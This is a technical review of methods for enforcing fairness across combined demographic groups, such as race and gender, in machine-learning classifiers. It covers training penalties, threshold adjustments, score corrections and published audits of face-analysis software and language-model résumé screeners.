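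The method was tested on records of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted from 122 features whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the auditor searched for unequal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial. Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of 30%. The model reached about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025, equivalent to a subgroup having about 50 more or fewer false alarms than it would at the overall rate. Removing the gap entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, which halved the model's improvement over always predicting low crime. These figures were measured on the training data, so the gap may be larger in new communities.

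### A penalty for the largest ratio

Foulds and colleagues add the unfairness to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training:

prediction loss + λ · max(0, ε(model) − ε₁)

Here ε(model) is the largest log ratio between any two combined groups, ε₁ is the target, and λ sets the penalty's weight. They train without the penalty for 50 of the 500 iterations because this helps the network converge. They also recommend against estimating ε from small batches, where some combined groups may have hardly any members.

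Training requires a smooth function, but a count of yes-or-no decisions jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off, so Foulds and colleagues calculate ε from the predicted probabilities instead. A tool can therefore satisfy the constraint while its decisions still favour one group. Suppose that everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 30%, while in another group 30% of people have a probability near 100% and the rest near zero. The average probabilities are equal, but with a cut-off of 50% the tool selects nobody from the first group and 30% of the second.

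The difference was large in practice. On census data with race, gender and nationality as protected attributes, the penalty reduced the worst ratio between groups' average probabilities from 5.2 to 1.5. For actual decisions, it fell only from 8.3 to 5.0. The next table gives results for decisions, with the target set to zero. It also includes a network that Foulds and colleagues trained with a penalty on Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap:

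| | Accuracy | Worst ratio between combined groups | Largest weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, no penalty | 83.9% | 8.3 | 0.040 |
| Census income, penalty on the ratio | 81.1% | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Census income, penalty on the weighted gap | 83.5% | 6.3 | 0.017 |
| Criminal records, no penalty | 70.0% | 2.5 | 0.062 |
| Criminal records, penalty on the ratio | 68.6% | 1.2 | 0.015 |
| Criminal records, penalty on the weighted gap | 69.0% | 2.3 | 0.017 |

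On the criminal records, both penalties cut the weighted gap by about three quarters and reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but only the ratio penalty brought the combined groups close together. On the census data, the weighted penalty reduced accuracy less than the ratio penalty did, but again left a wider ratio.

A penalty does not guarantee that the model meets the target. With ε₁ set to the four-fifths rule, which allows a ratio of 1.25, the census model's decisions still had a worst ratio of 5.3. Anyone who trains this way should check whether the final decisions meet the target, and may need to increase λ or change the cut-off.

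### Separate cut-offs for combined groups

Yang and colleagues derive the form of the most accurate classifier under group constraints and use it to build an algorithm called GroupFair. In each round, the algorithm finds the best classifier for the current penalties, then raises the penalties on violated constraints and lowers them on the others. The final classifier averages the classifiers from all rounds.

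GroupFair can find the best classifier in two ways. The first retrains a model on reweighted examples in every round. The second, the plug-in version, estimates each applicant's probability of a favourable label once, then adjusts only the probability threshold for each combined group. The plug-in version is much faster, but in the paper's tests it violated the constraints on new data more often, perhaps because of errors in the estimated probabilities.

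The theory also shows how univariate constraints limit the adjustments a classifier can make. Even when each constraint concerns a single attribute, the most accurate classifier may treat every combined group differently, but each applicant's adjustment is the sum of the adjustments for the constrained groups they belong to. For example, under univariate constraints on selection rates, Black women receive the adjustment for women plus the one for Black applicants, whereas under joint constraints they have a separate adjustment.

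Separate adjustments for sex and race cannot fix a crossed pattern, such as a tool selecting too few white men and Black women and too many Black men and white women. Let m, f, w and b be the adjustments in favour of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. To correct the pattern, m + w and f + b must be positive, while m + b and f + w must be negative. But the two sums in each pair add up to m + f + w + b, which cannot be both positive and negative.

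Both versions of GroupFair can use protected attributes when making a decision. The plug-in version applies different cut-offs to different combined groups, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. It is easier to use where the law permits this, or as a benchmark for how much accuracy a lawful method loses.

### Adding a constraint when a model breaks it

A mixed-integer program enforces the limit on discrimination strictly, whereas a penalty can miss its target and the learner and auditor meet theirs only approximately. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each person's predicted outcome. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses one such program to train the classifier and another to find the subgroups that need a constraint.

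Given enough time, such a solver finds the most accurate model of the chosen type that satisfies the constraints and proves that no better one exists. In the main experiments, each run had four hours and used data on 10,000 people for training and 10,000 for testing. The constraints limited size-weighted gaps in false positive rates. The constrained linear models lost a modest amount of accuracy, and in some cases hardly any. They met the limit almost exactly on the training data, and on the test data the gap was usually less than 1.5 times the limit.

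On one of the five datasets, GerryFair had lower accuracy and exceeded the limit even on the training data. The comparison also shows that models were less accurate when protecting every subgroup definable by a linear threshold than when protecting only conjunctions of attributes, a smaller class.

The approach suits small, interpretable models. With an added penalty on the number of features, the solver set 54% of the coefficients to zero, mostly without much loss of accuracy. But it struggled to train sets of three if-then rules in the same four hours, and it is far from able to train a large neural network.

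The paper sets ratio measures aside because they are not linear. This is an obstacle when searching for the subgroup with the worst ratio, but not when imposing a fixed limit on a known list of groups. An employer could add to the same program the 29 linear inequalities that limit the ratio of selection rates among New York's 14 combined groups. The smallest groups would then receive full protection, which they do not get when groups are weighted by size.

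### Correcting scores one attribute at a time

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, correct a model's scores for one attribute, then correct the results for the next. For gender, a correction has three steps:

1. Find the applicant's percentile among applicants of the same gender.
2. Look up the score at that percentile for each gender.
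3. Replace the applicant's score with the average of these scores, weighted by the share of each gender.

Suppose men and women are equally common, and a woman's score of 52 puts her at the 70th percentile of women. If the man at the 70th percentile of men scores 60, the correction gives both of them the average, 56. Once every score is corrected this way, men and women have the same distribution of scores, so any single cut-off selects the same share of each group. The new distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre. Among all corrections that give the two groups the same distribution, this one adds the least to the mean squared error.

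An employer can also correct the scores only partly and choose how much to correct for each attribute. Keeping a quarter of the original gap would give the woman a score of 55 and the man 57. Hu and colleagues see this choice as an advantage over merging the attributes into a single list of combined groups, because an employer might want to correct fully for gender and only partly for age.

The paper's Proposition 5 states that the order of the attributes makes no difference and that the final result is the barycentre of all the combined groups, which would be joint parity. The corrections as written do not achieve this. In a crossed pattern, all men have the same distribution of scores as all women, and all white applicants have the same distribution as all Black applicants, so both corrections leave every score unchanged and the combined groups remain as far apart as before. The paper's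 measure of unfairness, which adds up the gaps for each attribute, is zero before and after the corrections.

A later correction can even undo an earlier one. Take four combined groups of equal size. All white men score 20 and all Black men score 80, while half of the women of each race score 20 and half score 80. Half of the men and half of the women score 80, so the gender correction changes nothing. The race correction then moves some people to 50, with ties broken at random:

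| Score | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 80 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A cut-off of 80 previously selected equal shares of men and women, but it now selects twice as large a share of women as of men. The order of the corrections matters, because correcting for gender last would have removed this gap.

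The proposition fails because men's scores as a whole are a mixture of white men's and Black men's scores, not their barycentre. Correcting for race separately among men and among women, and then correcting for gender, fixes this and produces joint parity. Starting with gender within each race gives the same result. But both orders need the score distribution of every combined group, and a group of 17 people is too small to estimate one well. As published, the sequence guarantees exact parity only for the attribute it corrects last.

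For American hiring there is also a legal obstacle. Adjusting scores by gender and race amounts to using a different cut-off for each group.

### What the joint constraint adds to the cost

Few experiments compare the accuracy of joint and univariate training directly. Yang and colleagues ran both kinds on the same datasets, but with different measures of unfairness. They used the plain gap for single attributes and the size-weighted gap for subgroups, because most intersections were empty. The accuracy figures are therefore not comparable, but the average training times give some idea of the computing cost:

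| | Adult census | German credit | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, single attributes | 8.5 s | 4.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Plug-in, all subgroups | 699.8 s | 13.0 s | 17.7 s |
| Retraining, single attributes | 424.0 s | 187.0 s | 68.6 s |
| Retraining, all subgroups | 817.0 s | 40.4 s | 49.4 s |
| Kearns and colleagues, all subgroups | 2,213.7 s | 821.5 s | 1,674.4 s |

"All subgroups" means those defined by any set of the protected attributes. On the census data, the plug-in version took 82 times as long to cover all subgroups as to apply univariate constraints, but still less than 12 minutes. Retraining to cover all subgroups was faster than retraining under univariate constraints on two of the three datasets. At this scale, computing time is rarely a good reason to prefer univariate constraints.

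A rough comparison using the criminal records assumes that the four groups are equal in size and that the method may only erase reoffences. At ε = 0.1, the joint constraint requires changing at least 5.4% of all records, slightly more than the 4.7% minimum for the univariate constraints. But the univariate constraints can leave Black men with a reoffence rate of 44.3% against 36.7% for white women, a ratio of 1.21. The two forms differ more under the tighter budget, where the joint constraint has no solution below about ε = 0.21 but the univariate constraints can be met down to about 0.10.

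How much more error a joint constraint adds than univariate constraints depends mainly on the interaction between the attributes. Take four equal-sized groups whose score distributions differ only by a constant, and suppose the original scores are the best possible predictions. If men score ten points more than women of the same race, and white applicants ten points more than Black applicants of the same gender, the univariate correction that adds the least error lowers white men's scores by ten points and raises Black women's by ten. This correction also produces joint parity, so the univariate and joint constraints both add 50 to the mean squared error.

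In a crossed pattern with a ten-point gap, univariate parity already holds, so enforcing it adds no error. Joint parity requires moving everyone's prediction by five points, which adds 25 to the mean squared error. Under these conditions, the joint constraint adds more error than the univariate one only when the attributes interact, and the extra error is the amount needed to remove that interaction. The relation is less exact for yes-or-no decisions, but joint parity was also less accurate than univariate parity in Yang and colleagues' three-attribute example.

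### Levelling down

A training algorithm that limits only the gap between groups can level down. In the accumulation pattern, for example, an employer could meet the four-fifths rule by raising Black women's rate from 43.35% to 48%, or by lowering white men's from 60% to 54.2%, which helps nobody. Both changes give an impact ratio of 0.80, and the prediction loss determines which one the algorithm produces.

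In the extreme case, a tool makes the same decision about everyone. Such a tool satisfies all the constraints that Kearns and colleagues impose, and they use this to show that a solution always exists. In their crime data, predicting low crime everywhere would produce no false positives in any subgroup.

Less extreme cases are harder to recognise from a summary. When Foulds and colleagues penalised the ratio on the census data, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, but the F1 score fell from 0.602 to 0.470. The F1 score drops when a model misses high earners or labels other people as high earners, so the model became much worse at identifying them. Neither figure shows whether disadvantaged groups gained selections or advantaged groups lost them. An employer needs each group's selection rate and true positive rate before and after training to find out.

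The choice of target can make some levelling down unavoidable. Calmon and colleagues used the overall rate as the target in the census experiment, and the method raised the proportion of women with high incomes and lowered the proportion of men by a much smaller amount. But on the criminal records, no group's reoffending rate rose.

The high penalty for adding an offence explains that difference, and it is also a useful remedy. If δ penalizes harmful changes heavily enough to rule them out, the method has to close the gap through changes that benefit people. The penalty also protects each person's recorded outcome, whereas a rule about group averages would allow some members to lose as long as others gained. However, it makes the constraints more likely to have no solution.

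For methods that train a model directly, an employer can add a floor for each group:

r(d) ≥ r₀(d) for every combined group d

Here r₀(d) is the group's selection rate under the model without fairness constraints. The floors add only |D| linear inequalities, so they are easy to include in a mixed-integer program. They work for loans or bail, but if the number of interviews is fixed, they would prevent any change in the groups' rates.

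Another option is to train several models and choose between them using a measure that also rewards good treatment of the worst-off group, such as the weighted average that Maheshwari and colleagues propose. This can rule out a levelled-down model, but only if at least one candidate is not levelled down. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* cites John Rawls's theory of justice as a reason to focus on the most disadvantaged groups, but its constraints limit gaps in both directions, so they do not themselves prevent levelling down.

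Score corrections have the same problem, since averaging men's and women's scores lowers the higher ones. An employer could instead raise every group to the distribution of the highest-scoring one. With two equal groups ten points apart, this adds 50 to the mean squared error, compared with 25 for the average. The choice matters if applicants need a fixed score to get a loan. It makes no difference if the ten highest-scoring applicants get interviews, because each applicant's rank depends only on their percentile within their own group, which both corrections preserve.

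## What measurements show when attributes are handled one at a time

A joint constraint reduces accuracy and needs more data, so the case for using one depends partly on how often single-attribute checks miss large gaps between groups defined by several attributes. In audits of existing systems, single-attribute checks usually detect a serious problem but understate how badly the system treats the worst-off group. Experiments on models that researchers have already corrected give more mixed results.

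### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of combined groups is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates, now of historical interest only, were:

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
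| Women | 10.7% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Each system had a gap of at least 12 points for gender or skin type alone, which would exceed any reasonable limit on single-attribute gaps. But the largest gap between groups defined by both attributes was 1.6 to 1.8 times the largest single-attribute gap.

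For Face++, the error rate was almost the same for darker- and lighter-skinned men, but differed by about 25 percentage points between darker- and lighter-skinned women. A developer who saw only error rates by skin type might have collected more pictures of darker-skinned men, for whom the software already worked well.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. This suggests that publishing the combined rates put pressure on the companies named, though they might have improved their software anyway.

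### Language models that score résumés

Newer audits test large language models as résumé screeners by varying the names on otherwise comparable résumés to signal race and gender, then comparing the model's decisions. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score, from 0 to 100, about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned qualifications at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

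They also estimated the effect on hiring if everyone with a score of at least 80 got the job, which was about 35% of candidates. The hiring gaps for single attributes in the table assume four groups of equal size:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Difference in hiring rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +0.452 | +2.3 |
| Black minus white candidates | −0.074 | −0.6 |
| Black men minus white men | −0.303 | −1.4 |
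| Black women minus white women | +0.156 | +0.3 |
| Black women minus Black men | +0.682 | +3.1 |

Black men score 0.303 points lower than white men, four times the average race gap, while Black women score higher than white women. These two effects largely cancel out in the average race gap, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who looked at each attribute alone would conclude that the model slightly favours women and that race hardly matters.

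The differences are small, however. The lowest impact ratio is about 0.98 for race, 0.94 for gender and 0.91 for the combined groups, so the model passes the four-fifths rule on every comparison. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, it would pass both univariate constraints but fail the joint one.

In the 2025 journal version, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, bringing the total to five models, and estimated differences in hiring probability of about one to three percentage points. The researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men lower than white men. The experiments cover only entry-level jobs and simple, standardised résumés.

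Black men also did worst in a test of three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, compared 554 résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put different names on each résumé and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison:

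| Comparison | Tests significantly favouring the first group | Tests significantly favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% |

The rows below the top two show that Black men lost to white men in every test and to Black women in two thirds of tests. The top two rows alone would suggest that Black women do worst, since the models tend to favour white names and male names. Wilson and Caliskan did not compare Black women with white men, or Black men with white women.

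Male names can win more often overall even when female names win more often within each race. Each test selects the top 10% from a different pool, and the share of tests won is not a selection rate, so the averaging formula does not apply to these percentages.

The race result also depends on the choice of names. The main tests used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names, to reflect the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

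*AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a study by Haim and colleagues in which names associated with Black women, rather than Black men, drew the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates. Because the worst-off group can vary, an auditor cannot use one study to decide which single combined group to monitor in another system.

### Newer models and conflicting audits

The direction of bias seems to have changed since 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would advance candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

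Gao and colleagues gave the models candidates from all four combinations of race and gender but report only the race and gender gaps. Because the four groups are equal in size, white men's lead over Black women equals the sum of the two gaps. For GPT-3.5-turbo that is about four points, assuming the race gap is the same in both parts of the experiment. The two gaps are not enough to work out how the model treats Black men compared with white men.

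This omission matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, whose race and gender gaps are both about 0.1 points. A model with equal rates for all four groups would produce gaps this small, but so would a model with a crossed pattern. Gao and colleagues could show which is the case by publishing the four rates.

Audits of the same model can disagree. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues, who used different résumés and asked for a yes or no instead of a score, found that it favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of one ChatGPT version, one that found extensive gender and racial bias and one that found neither. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that in Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit of hiring, lending and triage, ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects. A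 gap of two or three points in one experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants in an employer's own process.

### Audits with real applicants

Gaps between real applicants can be much larger, because their experience and education also differ. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had ten systems score roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. They counted a score at or above the system's median as a selection. The table gives the lowest impact ratios, along with the product of the gender and race ratios:

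| System | Gender | Race | Product | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.89 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.77 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.63 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.60 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.69 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.66 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.63 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.666 |
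| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.64 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.69 | 0.620 |

At the four-fifths threshold, checking attributes separately or jointly leads to the same result for nine of the ten systems. Match Score passes both checks, and eight language models already fail on race alone. The tenth system, DeepSeek R1, passes on gender and on race separately but fails on the combination. Its pass on race is uncertain because the ratio has a margin of error of 0.040.

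In every row, the combined ratio is within 0.07 of the product of the gender and race ratios. This is roughly what accumulation would produce, so an auditor who knew only those two ratios could have estimated the combined one fairly well. Relying on this elsewhere would be unwise, because multiplying the ratios would completely miss a crossed pattern.

The study has two weaknesses. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score, and their product performs best. The figures for single attributes and for combinations seem to cover different people. Match Score selects 59.9% of men overall but at least 62.4% of men in every racial group, which is impossible if both figures describe the same men. Candidates could declare their gender, their race or both, so the overall figure probably includes men who did not declare a race.

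### Addition or interaction

A large gap for a combined group does not prove that its attributes interact. For example, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* measured how strongly CLIP, a model that links images to text, associates different groups with science or the arts. The effect size was 0.63 between men and women and 1.48 between white men and Black women. The second comparison changes race as well as gender, so race could account for the increase without any interaction.

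Many audits call a disparity intersectional if a combined group is further from some reference point than either of its attributes alone. Effects that only add up can also meet this test. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If these effects add up, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference (√(3² + 4²)), further than women or Muslims as a whole. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often audits can mistake such additive effects for intersectional ones.

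In tests on 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions, this criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 subgroups when used with the usual significance test. The researchers' own method predicts each subgroup's result by adding the effects of its attributes, then tests the difference between the actual result and this prediction. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset.

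Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people with six protected attributes. Each subgroup combined two attribute values, such as a gender identity and a sexual orientation. Under the same error control, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of subgroups and the additive method flagged 3.0%. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest in every model. A separate test that changed only a person's attributes found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

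These results concern the traits that models attribute to people, not decisions about them. The method is also less reliable with rounded questionnaire answers, where it falsely detected interactions in 20% of the datasets that had none. Still, the results suggest that interactions are much rarer than many audits imply.

People affected by an accumulated gap lose as many interviews as people affected by an interaction of the same size, but tighter limits on each attribute separately can close the accumulated gap.

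In these audits, single-attribute and joint checks agreed when one attribute had a gap far outside the tolerance, or when every gap was small. They disagreed when the single-attribute gaps were just within the tolerance but added up, as with DeepSeek R1. They could also disagree when an attribute had opposite effects in two subgroups, as race did for men and women in An and colleagues' study. None of the audits found a complete crossed pattern, but this pattern is the hardest to notice in studies that publish only single-attribute results.

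### After correction for single attributes

Correcting a model for each attribute makes univariate checks less informative, because it can remove the accumulated gaps and leave the interactions.

Kearns and colleagues examined this on four real datasets in a 2019 follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. Models trained for accuracy with constraints on each attribute separately still had substantial gaps between subgroups. Their algorithm, which constrains the subgroups directly, greatly reduced those gaps with a mild loss of accuracy.

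Correcting for one attribute can widen the gap for another that was left out. Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 correction methods and found that unfairness for the omitted attribute increased in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. An employer who corrects a tool for gender alone therefore needs to check race again afterwards.

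Chen and colleagues also found that correcting for several attributes reduced accuracy by about as much as correcting for one. But the F1 score, which reflects how well a model identifies positive cases, fell about twice as much with two attributes as with one. Measuring only accuracy can therefore make it look as if the additional correction barely reduces performance.

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares corrections for single attributes with corrections for combined groups in two text classifiers. One identified hate speech on Twitter, and the protected attributes were the gender, age, location and race of the person tweeting. The other distinguished nurses from surgeons by their online biographies, and the protected attributes were the person's gender and the wealth of their country. These are older models, so the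 results are mainly useful for comparing the constraints.

The table shows how far groups' true positive rates were from the overall rate, in percentage points. It covers single attributes and all their combinations. For each constraint, Subramanian and colleagues chose the fairest model that lost no more than 5% of its predictive performance on the development data:

| Constraint | Hate speech, largest gap | Hate speech, average gap | Occupation, largest gap | Occupation, average gap |
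|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 10.2 | 35.0 | 10.0 |
| Single attributes | 23.0 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| Full combinations only | 25.4 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| Single attributes and all combinations | 13.5 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 4.9 |

For hate speech, constraining single attributes gave the lowest average gap but left one group 23 points from the overall rate, the largest gap. Also constraining all combinations of attributes cut the largest gap to 13.5 points. According to the paper's text, this broader constraint also had the lowest average gap, but that contradicts the paper's own figures. For occupations, the single-attribute constraints did best on both measures.

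The number of attributes may explain part of the difference. Exact univariate parity leaves 11 differences between combined groups free to vary when there are four two-valued attributes, but only one when there are two. The tasks and data also differ, so two datasets are not enough to confirm this explanation.

Constraining only the full combinations of attributes did worse than constraining single attributes on both measures and both datasets. Equal rates across the full combinations guarantee equal rates across each single attribute only in data where the constraint holds. When groups are small, a constraint met in training may fail on new data.

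Subramanian and colleagues also tested a method that removes information about protected attributes from a model's internal representation of a text. For hate speech, applying it to single attributes and all their combinations produced a largest gap of 45.3 points, worse than the uncorrected model. When they allowed a 10% loss of performance, the gap was 19.9 points, compared with 24.2 points when they applied the method only to single attributes. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as whether attributes are corrected one at a time or jointly.

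Results for rankings are also mixed. In *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke altered training data with two methods, applying each either to one attribute at a time or jointly, by comparing every pair of combined groups. They then measured the most disadvantaged group's share of the top places in rankings based on criminal, recruitment and medical records. The joint version gave this group a larger share in four of eight comparisons, the one-at-a-time version did so in two, and they tied in two. No difference exceeded three percentage points. Rus and colleagues conclude that correcting attributes independently is not effective, but joint correction did only slightly better in these comparisons.

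### When corrections are combined

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested whether adding more corrections closes the remaining gaps between groups. They used models that predict whether patients with an irregular heartbeat will have a stroke within two years. They developed the models on 8,777 patients and tested them on 2,383 from other states, comparing groups defined by race and gender. The corrections could change the training data, the learning algorithm or the final predictions.

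Only 22.3% of single corrections reduced the equalized-odds gap, which compares error rates between groups, and the average gap rose by 7.2 percentage points. Combinations of corrections reduced the gap in 26.2% of cases but raised it by 16.3 points on average. On artificial data with biases designed to match particular corrections, single corrections reduced the gap by 1.8 points on average and combinations by 3.3. The methods worked when the researchers knew the source of the bias, which employers and hospitals seldom know.

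The effects of the corrections were also not additive. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, reweighting the training data and balancing the groups within the model reduced the equalized-odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4. Also adjusting the decision thresholds, as one might to satisfy a constraint on selection rates, halved the gap in the rate of positive predictions from 1.2 points to 0.6, but made the error rates slightly less equal, raising the equalized-odds gap to 1.8 points.

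Souligne and colleagues studied only one clinical task, and their test set had about 350 strokes to divide among the groups. At least one reported improvement is also doubtful. They say a combination of corrections reduced the equalized-odds gap of a support vector machine, another type of classifier, by 36.2 points, to 13.8. Elsewhere they give the uncorrected model's gap as 17.4 points, which would make the reduction only 3.6.
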